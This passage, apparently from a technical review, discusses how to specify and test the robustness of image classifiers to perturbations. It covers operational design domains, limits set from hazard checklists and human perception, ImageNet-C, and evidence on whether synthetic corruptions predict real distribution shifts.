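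This argument does not hold if someone is trying to cause failures. Attackers choose perturbations deliberately, so even a one-in-a-million perturbation is a threat if they can calculate it. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable against an effective adversary. Zhao accordingly links worst-case measures to security and probabilistic ones to safety. Worst-case measures suit malware detectors and face-recognition locks, while probabilistic ones usually suit weather forecasting models.

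Even without an attacker, a low failure probability may still be too high. If a car's camera takes 30 pictures a second and the system fails on one in a million, it will fail about once every nine hours of driving. As with the aircraft system that looks for no-entry signs, combining several pictures helps only if they do not all fail together. A limit on the failure probability must therefore account for how often the system runs and how the rest of the system handles errors.

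The probability also depends on the assumed distribution. In *PRBench*, the ordinary network kept its correct answers 62% of the time under one type of random noise, but only 44% and 43% under two others at the same nominal strength of 0.1. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution is unknown. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) argues that probabilistic measures overestimate robustness and that existing measures often disagree fundamentally. A worst-case requirement needs no distribution, but it is very sensitive to the limits of the permitted range, because a single failure just inside them violates the requirement, while failures just outside are ignored.

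The choice can also affect which network a buyer should prefer. This table compares the ordinary network from *PRBench* with one trained on adversarial perturbations. The two middle rows combine the published accuracy and noise figures:

| Share of all images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Right without noise | 94.9% | 83.8% |
| Right before and after random noise of up to 0.03 | 92.6% | 83.5% |
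| Right before and after random noise of up to 0.1 | 58.5% | 81.0% |
| Right under the strongest adversarial search | 0% | 46.3% |

The ordinary network is better by nine percentage points under mild random noise, while the adversarially trained network is much better under strong noise or attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest there may be little practical need to train specifically for random perturbations, because adversarial training already protects against them. But their noise figures leave out images that a network gets wrong before any noise is added, and adversarial training produces more of these. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, propose a compromise that gives the most extreme adversarial examples less weight in training. They report that it consistently improves robustness to random perturbations.

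Some applications need both kinds of requirement. A traffic-sign reader has to handle dirt and poor light, as well as stickers that people may put on signs. Its requirement could limit how often it misreads each sign under random dirt and lighting changes, and separately limit the share of signs for which a specified adversarial search finds simulated stickers that cause a misreading. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, formal verification may be able to cover whole ranges of flight conditions instead of small changes around individual examples.

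## Choosing which perturbations to require

A low violation rate is reassuring only if the tested perturbations resemble what the system will encounter in use. A system that reads road signs can give the same answer under every brightness change in its requirement and still fail in rain because nobody listed water drops on the windscreen. Tamponi and colleagues see no unambiguous way to define the relevant perturbations, partly because real environments contain uncertainties that are hard to anticipate. Engineers can still derive much of the list from a description of the intended use and record a reason for each entry.

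### Where the domain ends

Makers of automated vehicles call this description the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is designed to work. It usually covers road types, speeds, weather, light and traffic. Aviation engineers use the same term. For a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, the description might list the airports, the hours of operation and how worn the painted lines may be. The developers of SMIRK, the experimental emergency brake, had to test different poses and clothing but could leave out fog and darkness because the system is designed for clear daytime weather.

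Learned systems need this description more than ordinary programs do. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that data determine most of what a learned component does, whereas an ordinary program follows its instructions. A reviewer therefore cannot learn how the component behaves in fog by reading its code, so the description has to specify which conditions the data must include. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that has to work at all hours, whose developers would collect images in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under urban street lighting.

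The 2025 ISO/IEC draft distinguishes robustness inside the domain from robustness outside it. In its example of a German speech recogniser, the domain includes noise and rare words but excludes Austrian German because its vocabulary and pronunciation differ. Rare conditions can still be inside the domain, so a failure on an unusual technical term counts against the recogniser. Tests outside the domain can cover Austrian German alone, add Swiss German, or include every German-speaking community elsewhere.

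A developer can exploit this boundary by redefining the product. If the recogniser struggles with Bavarian speakers, calling it a recogniser of "standard German" is easier than improving it. The change is legitimate if the product is then kept away from Bavarian speakers. Otherwise, it will still fail on them, but the tests will no longer count those failures. A requirement can guard against this by limiting how many inputs may come from outside the domain and stating what the system must do with them. The draft allows a system to achieve robustness by handing over to a human operator, in which case testers have to measure how reliably the system detects when to hand over.

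### Working down from the domain and up from failures

The top-down route starts with the domain and divides it into smaller and smaller parts. For a self-driving car, the draft splits the surroundings into weather, lighting and road conditions. Hawkins and colleagues suggest also looking at differences between the people or objects themselves, such as patients of different ethnicity, and at the known ways in which the sensors fail. For a system that reads speed-limit signs, the result might look like this, with invented figures:

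| Condition in the domain | Effect on the image | Perturbation class | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk to bright sun | Darker or brighter | Change of brightness | 80% darker to 30% brighter |
| Fog, visibility at least 200 m | Less contrast at a distance | Simulated fog | Visibility from 200 m upwards |
| Up to 100 km/h on rough roads | Smeared edges | Motion blur | Up to 4 pixels |
| Camera behind a windscreen | Drops and dirt | Blurred or opaque spots | Up to 5% of the image |

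The bottom-up route is to examine failures in the field for categories that nobody had foreseen. Developers could have found the poor lighting in Thai eye clinics this way. One failure should lead to a whole class of perturbations, because a developer could easily fix the system for only the one image that failed. If a wet windscreen causes a misreading, for example, testers should add drops of many sizes and positions.

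The draft recommends the top-down route at the start of a project, when there are no failures to study. That route relies on the imagination of the people doing it. The bottom-up route doesn't, but it requires someone to experience and notice the failure. If the system silently overlooks a sign, for example, there may be no record of it. The two routes therefore work best together, and the draft lets developers adjust the risks and the domain as they learn more.

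### A checklist of hazards

A method from chemical engineering, the Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), makes the top-down route less dependent on imagination. The chemical company ICI developed it in the early 1970s, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018). A team of people from different disciplines combines each item in a plant with a parameter and a guide word, such as "valve", "flow" and "too much", and asks what would happen. According to the same paper, the method needs changes before it suits automated vehicles, because the standard has no guide words for their tasks.

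CV-HAZOP is a version of HAZOP for computer vision. It combines parameters and guide words with each element on the path from the light source through the air to the object, the camera and the algorithm. One of its 1,470 entries concerns camera focus, which leads to blur as a perturbation. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) describes the catalogue as a basis for judging how thorough a test set is.

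Hu and colleagues used the hazard catalogue CV-HAZOP to choose perturbations for their requirements on correctness and prediction preservation. They removed entries about the algorithm, the number of cameras and changes over time, because altering a single image cannot represent them. That left 954 entries. They took 50 ready-made image transformations from a software library and a benchmark. Of these, 45 matched a hazard in the catalogue, and 31 could also vary continuously in strength. Keeping one transformation per hazard reduced the list to eight.

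The checklist provides a documented reason for every perturbation on the final list, but the list is incomplete because Hu and colleagues started from transformations that programmers had already written. If each of the eight transformations represents one checklist entry, they cover less than 1% of the 954 entries. They do not include rain or an object blocking the view. A developer of a particular product would do better to start from the checklist entries that apply to that product and then find or write a transformation for each.

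### Human eyesight as the limit

A transformation's settings are a poor measure of its strength. The same increase in brightness can make a car easier to see in a dark photograph but wash out a bright photograph. Hu and colleagues therefore used Visual Information Fidelity, a score that estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives. They defined "visual change" as 1 minus this score. Visual change is 0 if people cannot see the alteration or if it improves the image, and 1 if all the information is lost.

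Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 participants online to find out how much visual change people tolerate. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and had to say whether the image showed a car. For each transformation, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. In total, the researchers collected 40,000 judgements of altered images and 40,000 of originals.

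They then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the level at which human performance dropped significantly. That level became the limit in the requirement:

| Transformation | Limit for correctness preservation | Limit for prediction preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
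| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift of red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, a system's accuracy must not fall as long as the visual change is at most 0.84. The limits for accuracy and for consistent answers can differ widely. For contrast, people remained as accurate as before up to 0.77, but their answers started to differ from those for the originals at 0.28.

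The limits apply only to similar images, so a new kind of image needs a new experiment. On the small, coarse images of CIFAR-10, for example, the limits were 0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression. Hu and colleagues also checked whether the limits hold for other images of the same kind by recalculating the results from two random subsets, each containing 60% of the images. Neither subset's results differed noticeably from the full results. This is a weak check because every judgement in the subsets was also in the full results.

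The limits also depend on the number of participants in the experiment. With few participants, a small drop in human accuracy may not be statistically significant, which could lead to a higher limit and a stricter requirement for the machine.

### A pass rule without a margin

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers against these requirements, and none passed with 95% confidence. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points on ordinary photographs and by 0.8 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 images. A rule that gives all these systems the same result despite such differences is not much help to a buyer.

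The rule demands 95% confidence that accuracy does not fall at all. With Δ as the measured drop and σ as its standard deviation, a system passes if

Δ + 1.645 × σ ≤ 0

If a system is exactly as accurate on altered images as on originals, its measured drop in accuracy will vary around zero. It passes only if its measured accuracy is at least 1.645 standard deviations higher on the altered images, which happens by chance 5% of the time.

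ResNet50, a widely used classifier, is an example of how demanding this is. Its accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08% when noise was added to the images, a drop of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass with that much uncertainty, it would have had to score one point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which would put its accuracy above 100%.

The remedy is to specify a tolerable drop, as medical researchers do when they test whether a new drug is no worse than an old one. If a drop of up to 1.5 points were acceptable, the condition would be Δ + 1.645 × σ ≤ 1.5. ResNet50 would pass, with a left side of 1.45. It would fail with a margin of one point, although a larger test might change that. A system with no true drop would have a 95% chance of passing the one-point test if the standard deviation were about 0.3 points, half what it was here.

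Small changes in accuracy can hide serious failures. About 1% of the photographs in the full ImageNet collection show cars. If the test images had the same mix, a system that never recognised a car would be about 99% accurate. For a system that does detect cars, a drop of 0.45 percentage points in accuracy could mean that noise made it miss almost half of them. A requirement for detecting cars should therefore set its margin on sensitivity, the proportion of cars that the system detects.

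### When people are the wrong standard

Human performance is an attractive standard for a system that takes over a human task. If a driver can recognise a car through frost, a buyer can reasonably expect the machine to do the same. But the limits come from people who saw an image for a fifth of a second and answered a yes-or-no question. A driver can look for longer, so the limits may be too lenient. But a driver also has to judge distance and direction, and blur that still lets people guess "car" may make that impossible, so the limits could also be too strict.

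A larger experiment also casts doubt on using human limits to set requirements. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, compared 7,718 people with 21 networks on 14 kinds of image corruption, with 16 possible answers. No network matched human accuracy over the full range of visual change. But when Gaussian noise raised the visual change above 0.85, the three best networks were more accurate than people. A requirement that stopped at the human limit would therefore allow errors that existing networks can avoid.

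Perturbations that affect people similarly can also affect networks differently. Four kinds of noise had much the same effect on human accuracy, but networks performed better under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise once the visual change exceeded 0.8. Shen and colleagues suggest saving money by reusing human results for perturbations that look alike. But a tester who also dropped one of two similar perturbations from the network's test could miss a weakness.

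The visual change score works for changes such as noise and blur but not for a new viewpoint or a different pose. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), the underlying fidelity score had a correlation of 0.70 with labels for whether test images from an industrial dataset were valid, compared with 0.78 for another measure.

Some sensors have no natural human standard. Nobody drives by looking at raw radar signals, and a thermal camera can show a pedestrian whom a driver could not see in the dark. If engineers chose the thermal camera because people see badly at night, a limit based on human eyesight would exempt the system from the conditions they chose the camera for.

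### Setting strengths from measurements and physics

Developers can instead measure the conditions the system will operate in. They might record the light level on 1,000 drives throughout the year, since drives in July alone would not represent December, and set the limit at the darkest level they find. If the drives are independent and representative, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of future drives will be darker.

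A requirement can define the strength of a perturbation with categories or numbers. For a system that reads X-rays, Hawkins and colleagues suggest specifying the types of machine in use in British hospitals. For a model that estimates the life expectancy of patients with liver failure, they give a numerical range: the data must at least include bilirubin levels from 5.13 to 32.49. These figures are presumably in micromoles per litre, in which case the range starts at a normal level and ends only moderately above it. Many people with liver failure have much higher levels, so a developer who stopped at this minimum could leave out some of the sickest patients. Developers need to check ranges from historical records against the people the system will be used for.

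Physics can turn a condition in the domain into a strength. In uniform fog, the contrast of an object falls with distance:

remaining contrast = e^(−3d / V)

Here d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, the distance at which only about 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 200 metres, a sign 50 metres away keeps 47% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 22%. A test that reduces contrast equally across the whole photograph imitates fog poorly, because in real fog nearby objects remain clear.

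Camera noise follows a similar rule. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies randomly by about √N. With 10,000 photons the variation is 1% of the signal, and with 100 it is 10%. A tester who knows how much light the camera will receive at dusk can calculate how much of this noise to add. The camera's electronics add more noise, which the manufacturer can measure.

These calculations cover only the effects someone has included. Real fog also scatters the glare of headlights, and real darkness changes the camera's exposure time. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* warns that artificial images can look realistic to people while their underlying data differ considerably from those of real images. Developers therefore have to show that artificial test data are valid before relying on the results.

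### Combinations

Perturbations often occur together. At dusk there is less light, so the camera exposes each image for longer, which adds motion blur. The ISO/IEC draft requires testers to examine each perturbation separately where possible, and also to test meaningful combinations.

Testers cannot test every combination of perturbations. Eight perturbation classes with five strengths each give 40 single conditions, 700 pairs and 7,000 triples. If each class can also be absent, there are 6⁸ combinations in all, or about 1.7 million. With 1,000 photographs per combination and 100 photographs a second, the full test would take more than six months, while the pairs alone would take about two hours. But the 954 entries that Hu and colleagues kept would form 454,581 pairs. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) reports the same rapid growth in combinations when testers try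 to cover a catalogue of risks systematically.

Instead of testing every combination, software testers often choose a small set that contains every pair of settings at least once. For eight classes with six settings each, this takes at least 36 combinations, and a few dozen are enough. But most of the eight perturbations are then active at the same time, so many of the images may be unrecognisable to anyone, and it is hard to tell which pair caused a failure.

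Tests of combined perturbations are usually more informative if they use combinations that share a cause, such as darkness, noise and motion blur, and leave out those that cannot occur, such as frost on a hot afternoon. Combinations need their own strength limits, because a person may recognise a car through frost or through noise but not through both, and the limits that Hu and colleagues measured apply to one transformation at a time.

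### Tiny pixel changes and real attackers

Much research on robustness uses a perturbation class that does not come from any domain of use. It allows an adversary to change an image in any way as long as the total change to the pixels stays below a small limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that this class matches few real threats. They examined what attackers have to preserve in practice:

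| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| An appearance indistinguishable from a given original | No convincing case found |
| The content of a given original | Illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An innocent appearance | Playing a message that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant |
| A message or function | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

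People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen. Their viewers can see the difference but do not mind. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Either method works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks down signs, so a car has to cope with a missing one.

The usual measures of pixel change also match human perception poorly. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that small pixel changes sometimes greatly alter what people see. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that the original label no longer fits about 10% of adversarial images based on CIFAR-10. A model that kept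 the original label for those images would be wrong, as with the handwritten 3 that became a 5.

Gilmer and colleagues support their case with a small experiment on the best defended handwritten-digit classifier of the time. The classifier resisted tiny changes to an image, but it got every image wrong when they altered only the background around each digit, without trying to hide the changes. They could also fool it by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which typically took six attempts and required no information about the model.

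Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that small pixel changes, measured by ℓp norms, are a very limited class of perturbations and do not match real threats well. They defend the class because its exact definition lets researchers compare results and build on them. They also consider it almost certain that a system that fails under tiny changes will fail under more realistic attacks, although passing does not show that it will withstand them. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that nobody can formalise what it means for two images to have similar content, and that robustness to small pixel changes is the foundation for robustness to other kinds of change.

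There is also a case for requiring adversarial tests where there is no attacker, because random tests easily miss rare failures that a deliberate search might find. Carlini and colleagues argue that a system is unlikely to fail by chance if a powerful adversary cannot make it fail. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related case for testing with full access to a model, since attackers who know less should not be able to do more damage.

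This is a good argument for searching, but it leaves open which perturbations to search. An adversary limited to tiny pixel changes will never produce fog or a fallen sign, so its failure is no evidence about how the system handles either. Its success can also be misleading. The ordinary network in *PRBench* failed completely under such a search but performed well under mild random noise. For a system that nobody has a reason to attack, testers could instead search the perturbations on their own list. They could look, for example, for the combination of fog, darkness and blur within the stated limits that causes the most errors.

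If attacks are realistic, their likely frequency matters. Ian Goodfellow proposes weighting a model's accuracy with and without an attacker by how often each condition is expected in use. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The same calculation gives about 19% for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks from *PRBench*, using accuracy on unaltered images and under the strongest search. Attacks might be more frequent than that for a spam filter, but probably not for a crop monitor.

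Since no list of perturbations will be complete, Gilmer and colleagues also suggest keeping whole families of transformations out of training and using them only for the final test. A developer might train a sign reader on blur, noise and fog, and an independent tester might test it on water drops and shadows. Poor results would show that the system had learned to handle only the listed conditions, though good results would not prove that it can handle every unlisted one.

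## Whether test perturbations predict behaviour in use

Most perturbation tests use altered copies of ordinary inputs, because real photographs of fog or dirty lenses are expensive to collect and label. Passing such a test is useful only if systems that work well on the altered copies also work well in the real conditions. Researchers have studied this mainly with image classifiers, and their results conflict, partly because they measured robustness differently and partly because some artificial changes resemble real ones much more closely than others.

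### ImageNet-C and its fifteen corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich altered test photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, with 15 "corruptions", their term for fairly strong perturbations. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each has five strengths, which gives 75 altered versions of the test set.

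The score compares a network with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each corruption c:

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at the five strengths) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. But it also made fewer errors on unaltered photographs, 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared only the increase in errors that the corruptions caused, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Networks had become more accurate over the years, but they still lost about as much accuracy when images were corrupted.

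Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions as average performance weighted by how often each corruption occurs in practice, but their score gives all 15 corruptions the same weight. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the list has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, which together make up almost half the score, but no hidden objects, shifts or rotations. This list may suit comparisons between research models, but a parking camera that often films partly hidden children needs one that includes hidden objects.

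### Training on one kind of noise

A year earlier, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) had shown in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that robustness to one perturbation can fail to carry over to a similar one. They trained networks to sort images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Networks trained on one kind of distortion consistently outperformed people on that distortion. To people, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise, which makes each pixel randomly lighter or darker. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to guessing on uniform noise.

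Training on more kinds of distortion barely helped networks handle a kind they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out one of two types of noise. The networks did well on everything they had trained on but scored only 11–14% on the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise scored over 70%. A requirement that lists only "noise" is therefore too vague, because a developer could pass by testing one type even if the system fails on another.

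### Photographs that nobody altered

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to new photographs. The artificial conditions included image corruptions and adversarial perturbations. The natural ones included ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

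More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from accuracy. They fitted a curve, β, that predicts a model's accuracy on the new test set from its accuracy on the old one, using models without special robustness training. A model's "effective robustness" is how far it lies above the curve:

effective robustness = accuracy on new set − β(accuracy on old set)

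If models with 80% accuracy on the old set typically score 70% on the new one, a model that scores 80% on the old set and 73% on the new one has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

Effective robustness to image corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. For adversarial perturbations, it was −0.05. Some individual perturbations, such as changes in brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to new photographs.

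The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped only a little. At best, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

These results are less discouraging for a buyer than they sound. A buyer usually wants to know how accurate a system will be, and for models without robustness training, ordinary test accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly. ImageNetV2 is also a weak test of whether simulated fog predicts real fog, because it contains no deliberate fog, noise or blur.

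### Real blur and French shops

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, made a more direct comparison. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from the website Flickr and compared error rates on these with error rates on ImageNet-C's simulated blurs:

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Errors on simulated blur | Errors on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
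| About ten times as many labelled images | 59% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial | 74% | 71.6% |

AugMix and DeepAugment are forms of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training data. Neither uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C. AugMix combines simple changes, such as shifts and reduced colours. DeepAugment passes each image through another network whose internal workings have been randomly distorted.

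The networks ranked in nearly the same order on simulated blur as on real blur, so the simulated results would have helped a buyer choose between them. Those results were a much worse guide to the size of an improvement. The best training method reduced the error rate by 20 percentage points on simulated blur but by only seven on real blur. The network trained with that method would have met a threshold such as "at most 50% errors on blurred images" on simulated blur but not on real blur.

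Another test used pictures of shopfronts from Google Street View. The training images came from the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019. An ordinary network misclassified 27.2% of new images of the same kind, 28.6% of images from an older camera and 27.7% of images from 2017. It misclassified 56.7% of images from France, where the buildings and shopfronts look different. AugMix reduced this to 55.4%, and the other augmentation methods made it slightly worse. Blur and noise don't reproduce the differences between American and French shopfronts, so testing with such perturbations could not have revealed the problem.

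### Similarity between training and test

Taori and colleagues found little benefit from artificial changes, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found a clear one for blur. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) offers the explanation that robustness carries over between changes that a network represents similarly. Taori's and Hendrycks's teams used different artificial and natural changes, and the artificial ones may have matched the natural ones more closely in one study than in the other.

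To measure similarity, Mintun and colleagues recorded how each change moves images in a network's internal representation. Let f(a) be the average movement that an altered training example of type a causes, and f̄(c) the average movement that corruption c causes. Then:

distance = smallest value of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖ over many sampled training alterations a

The formula uses the closest alteration instead of the average because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, errors on a type of noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

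Researchers trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple image changes. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the distance between the training changes and the corruption had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate. Some similarities were unexpected, such as the one between shifts and motion blur. Overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur, so training on shifts reduced errors on motion blur even though blur was not one of the training changes. Removing the tested corruptions from the training data is therefore not enough to keep the test independent.

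Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark. They created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinary network would find both benchmarks about equally hard. Its error rate was 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. The table shows how many percentage points of error each training method removed compared with that network:

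| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, was practically level with AugMix on ImageNet-C but kept only an eighth of its gain on the new set. AugMix kept more than half. (The combined method used different training settings, so its comparison with the ordinary network is less exact.)

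Results on the new benchmark also depend on which corruptions it includes. If two of its ten corruptions had been left out, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 57.4%.

### Building a more predictive list

If similarity matters, a list of test perturbations should cover many kinds of change. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this idea with 40 corruptions. They measured how much two corruptions "overlap" by training one network on each and checking how much each network improved on the corruption used to train the other.

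For example, suppose an ordinary network keeps 50% of its accuracy on blurred images, one trained on blur keeps 90%, and one trained on noise keeps 60%. On blurred images, noise training then provides a quarter of the benefit of blur training. If blur training provides a tenth of the benefit of noise training on noisy images, the overlap score is the average of the two fractions, about 0.18. A score of 1 would mean the two corruptions are interchangeable for training.

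Grouping the corruptions by overlap produced six categories, including spatial changes, blurs and lighting. Across 21 models, the accuracy drops from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both were in the same category, but only 0.10 when they were in different ones.

Laugros and colleagues then assembled thousands of benchmarks from these corruptions and compared them with five sets of unaltered images, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and drawings. The average correlation was 0.67 for benchmarks with six corruptions from two categories, 0.72 for those with one from each of the six categories, and 0.75 for those with three from each. For ImageNet-C it was 0.70. Broader benchmarks correlated better, but a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only a little over half of the variation between models.

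These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, probably because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting the part that a model's overall accuracy would predict. Laugros and colleagues state that their models had comparable accuracy, but one was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues report an error rate of 46.2% on unaltered images for such a network, almost twice that of an ordinary one. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect differences in overall accuracy.

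### Changes taken from the domain

Knowledge of a particular application can be more useful than breadth. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied three tasks in which a system has to work at new sites. For each, they asked what varies between sites without affecting the answer, and varied only that in training:

| Task | New sites | What they varied | Best other method | Targeted changes |
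|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify wild animals | Cameras | Background, within similar habitats | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Find tumours on tissue slides | Hospitals | Colour of the stain | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Identify birds by their calls | Microphones | Background sound and volume, within a region | 31.8% | 37.8% |

The scores come from real data from sites the models had not seen in training, so the benefit extended beyond artificial images. It was largest for tissue slides, where the laboratory's staining method is an obvious source of variation that a general list of blurs and noises would not include.

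The choice of perturbations needs care. In the animal camera photos, details such as the number of trees in the background are irrelevant, but the habitat is a useful clue, because a wild elephant is very unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest. Gao and colleagues therefore pasted animals only onto backgrounds from cameras that had photographed the same species. An invariance requirement covering every possible background would penalise a system for using the habitat, which would make sense only if users also wanted to find animals outside their normal range.

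These experiments concern training, so they don't prove that a test built from the same changes would predict performance equally well, but they do suggest where to look for test perturbations. For example, a hospital group could measure how much stain colours differ between its laboratories and use that range as the limit in the requirement.

### Conditions missing from the list

In a well-known case, an eye-disease system used in Thai clinics struggled with poor lighting, a condition that earlier tests had not covered. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand and found several social and environmental factors that affected the model's performance and the nurses' work.

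Accuracy tests can exclude unreadable images by design. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them "gradable". A test restricted to readable images cannot measure how often a clinic produces unreadable ones. An invariance test that counts only changed diagnoses can similarly miss cases where the system refuses to grade an image. A requirement for dim images should therefore limit both changed diagnoses and refusals.

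*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later trial of a system in the programme itself, where its accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7% among 7,651 patients. The programme referred 2,412 of them (31.5%) for eye disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. A clinic planning its appointments needs the referral figure as well as the accuracy, because each unreadable image can mean another trip for a patient.

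The pneumonia model that Freiesleben and Grote describe relied partly on hooks at the edges of chest X-rays. Blur, noise or a change of brightness would leave the hooks in place, so a model could pass all these tests without using any information from the lungs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that half the X-rays come from hospital A, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and half from hospital B, where 2% do. A model that recognises the hospital from a marker and flags everyone from A would find 94% of the pneumonia cases and clear 58% of the healthy patients. Its AUROC would be 0.76 across both hospitals but 0.5, no better than guessing, within either one.

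A tester who suspects the marker can cover it or swap it between images and check whether the answers change. Scoring each hospital separately, or using images from a third one, can reveal the problem even if the tester doesn't suspect the marker. Taori and colleagues cite evidence that chest X-ray classifiers are brittle even where nobody has recognised such a shortcut. Data from new sites complement a perturbation list because they change many things at once, including things nobody has thought of, although they don't show which change caused a failure.

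### Specification overfitting

Once a list of perturbations becomes a requirement, developers have a reason to tune their systems to it. This can lead to the specification overfitting that Roth and colleagues describe, where gains on the specified measure come with losses elsewhere. A milder problem is that a system may improve on the listed perturbations but hardly anywhere else, as happened with Patch Gaussian.

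Choosing a training technique by its ImageNet-C score can produce a worse classifier. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, DeepAugment cut the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 60.4% and also reduced errors on real blurry photographs. But when they used it to train a shopfront classifier, errors rose from 27.2% to 30.5% on ordinary shopfronts and from 56.7% to 59.1% on French ones.

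Adversarial training reduced accuracy more. The network in the blur table that was trained to withstand tiny pixel changes made more errors than the ordinary network on unaltered images, simulated blur and real blur. Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern with neighbouring video frames. On one set of videos, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they held up better than their accuracy on the original frames would predict. But that accuracy was so much lower that they were still 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than comparable models without that training.

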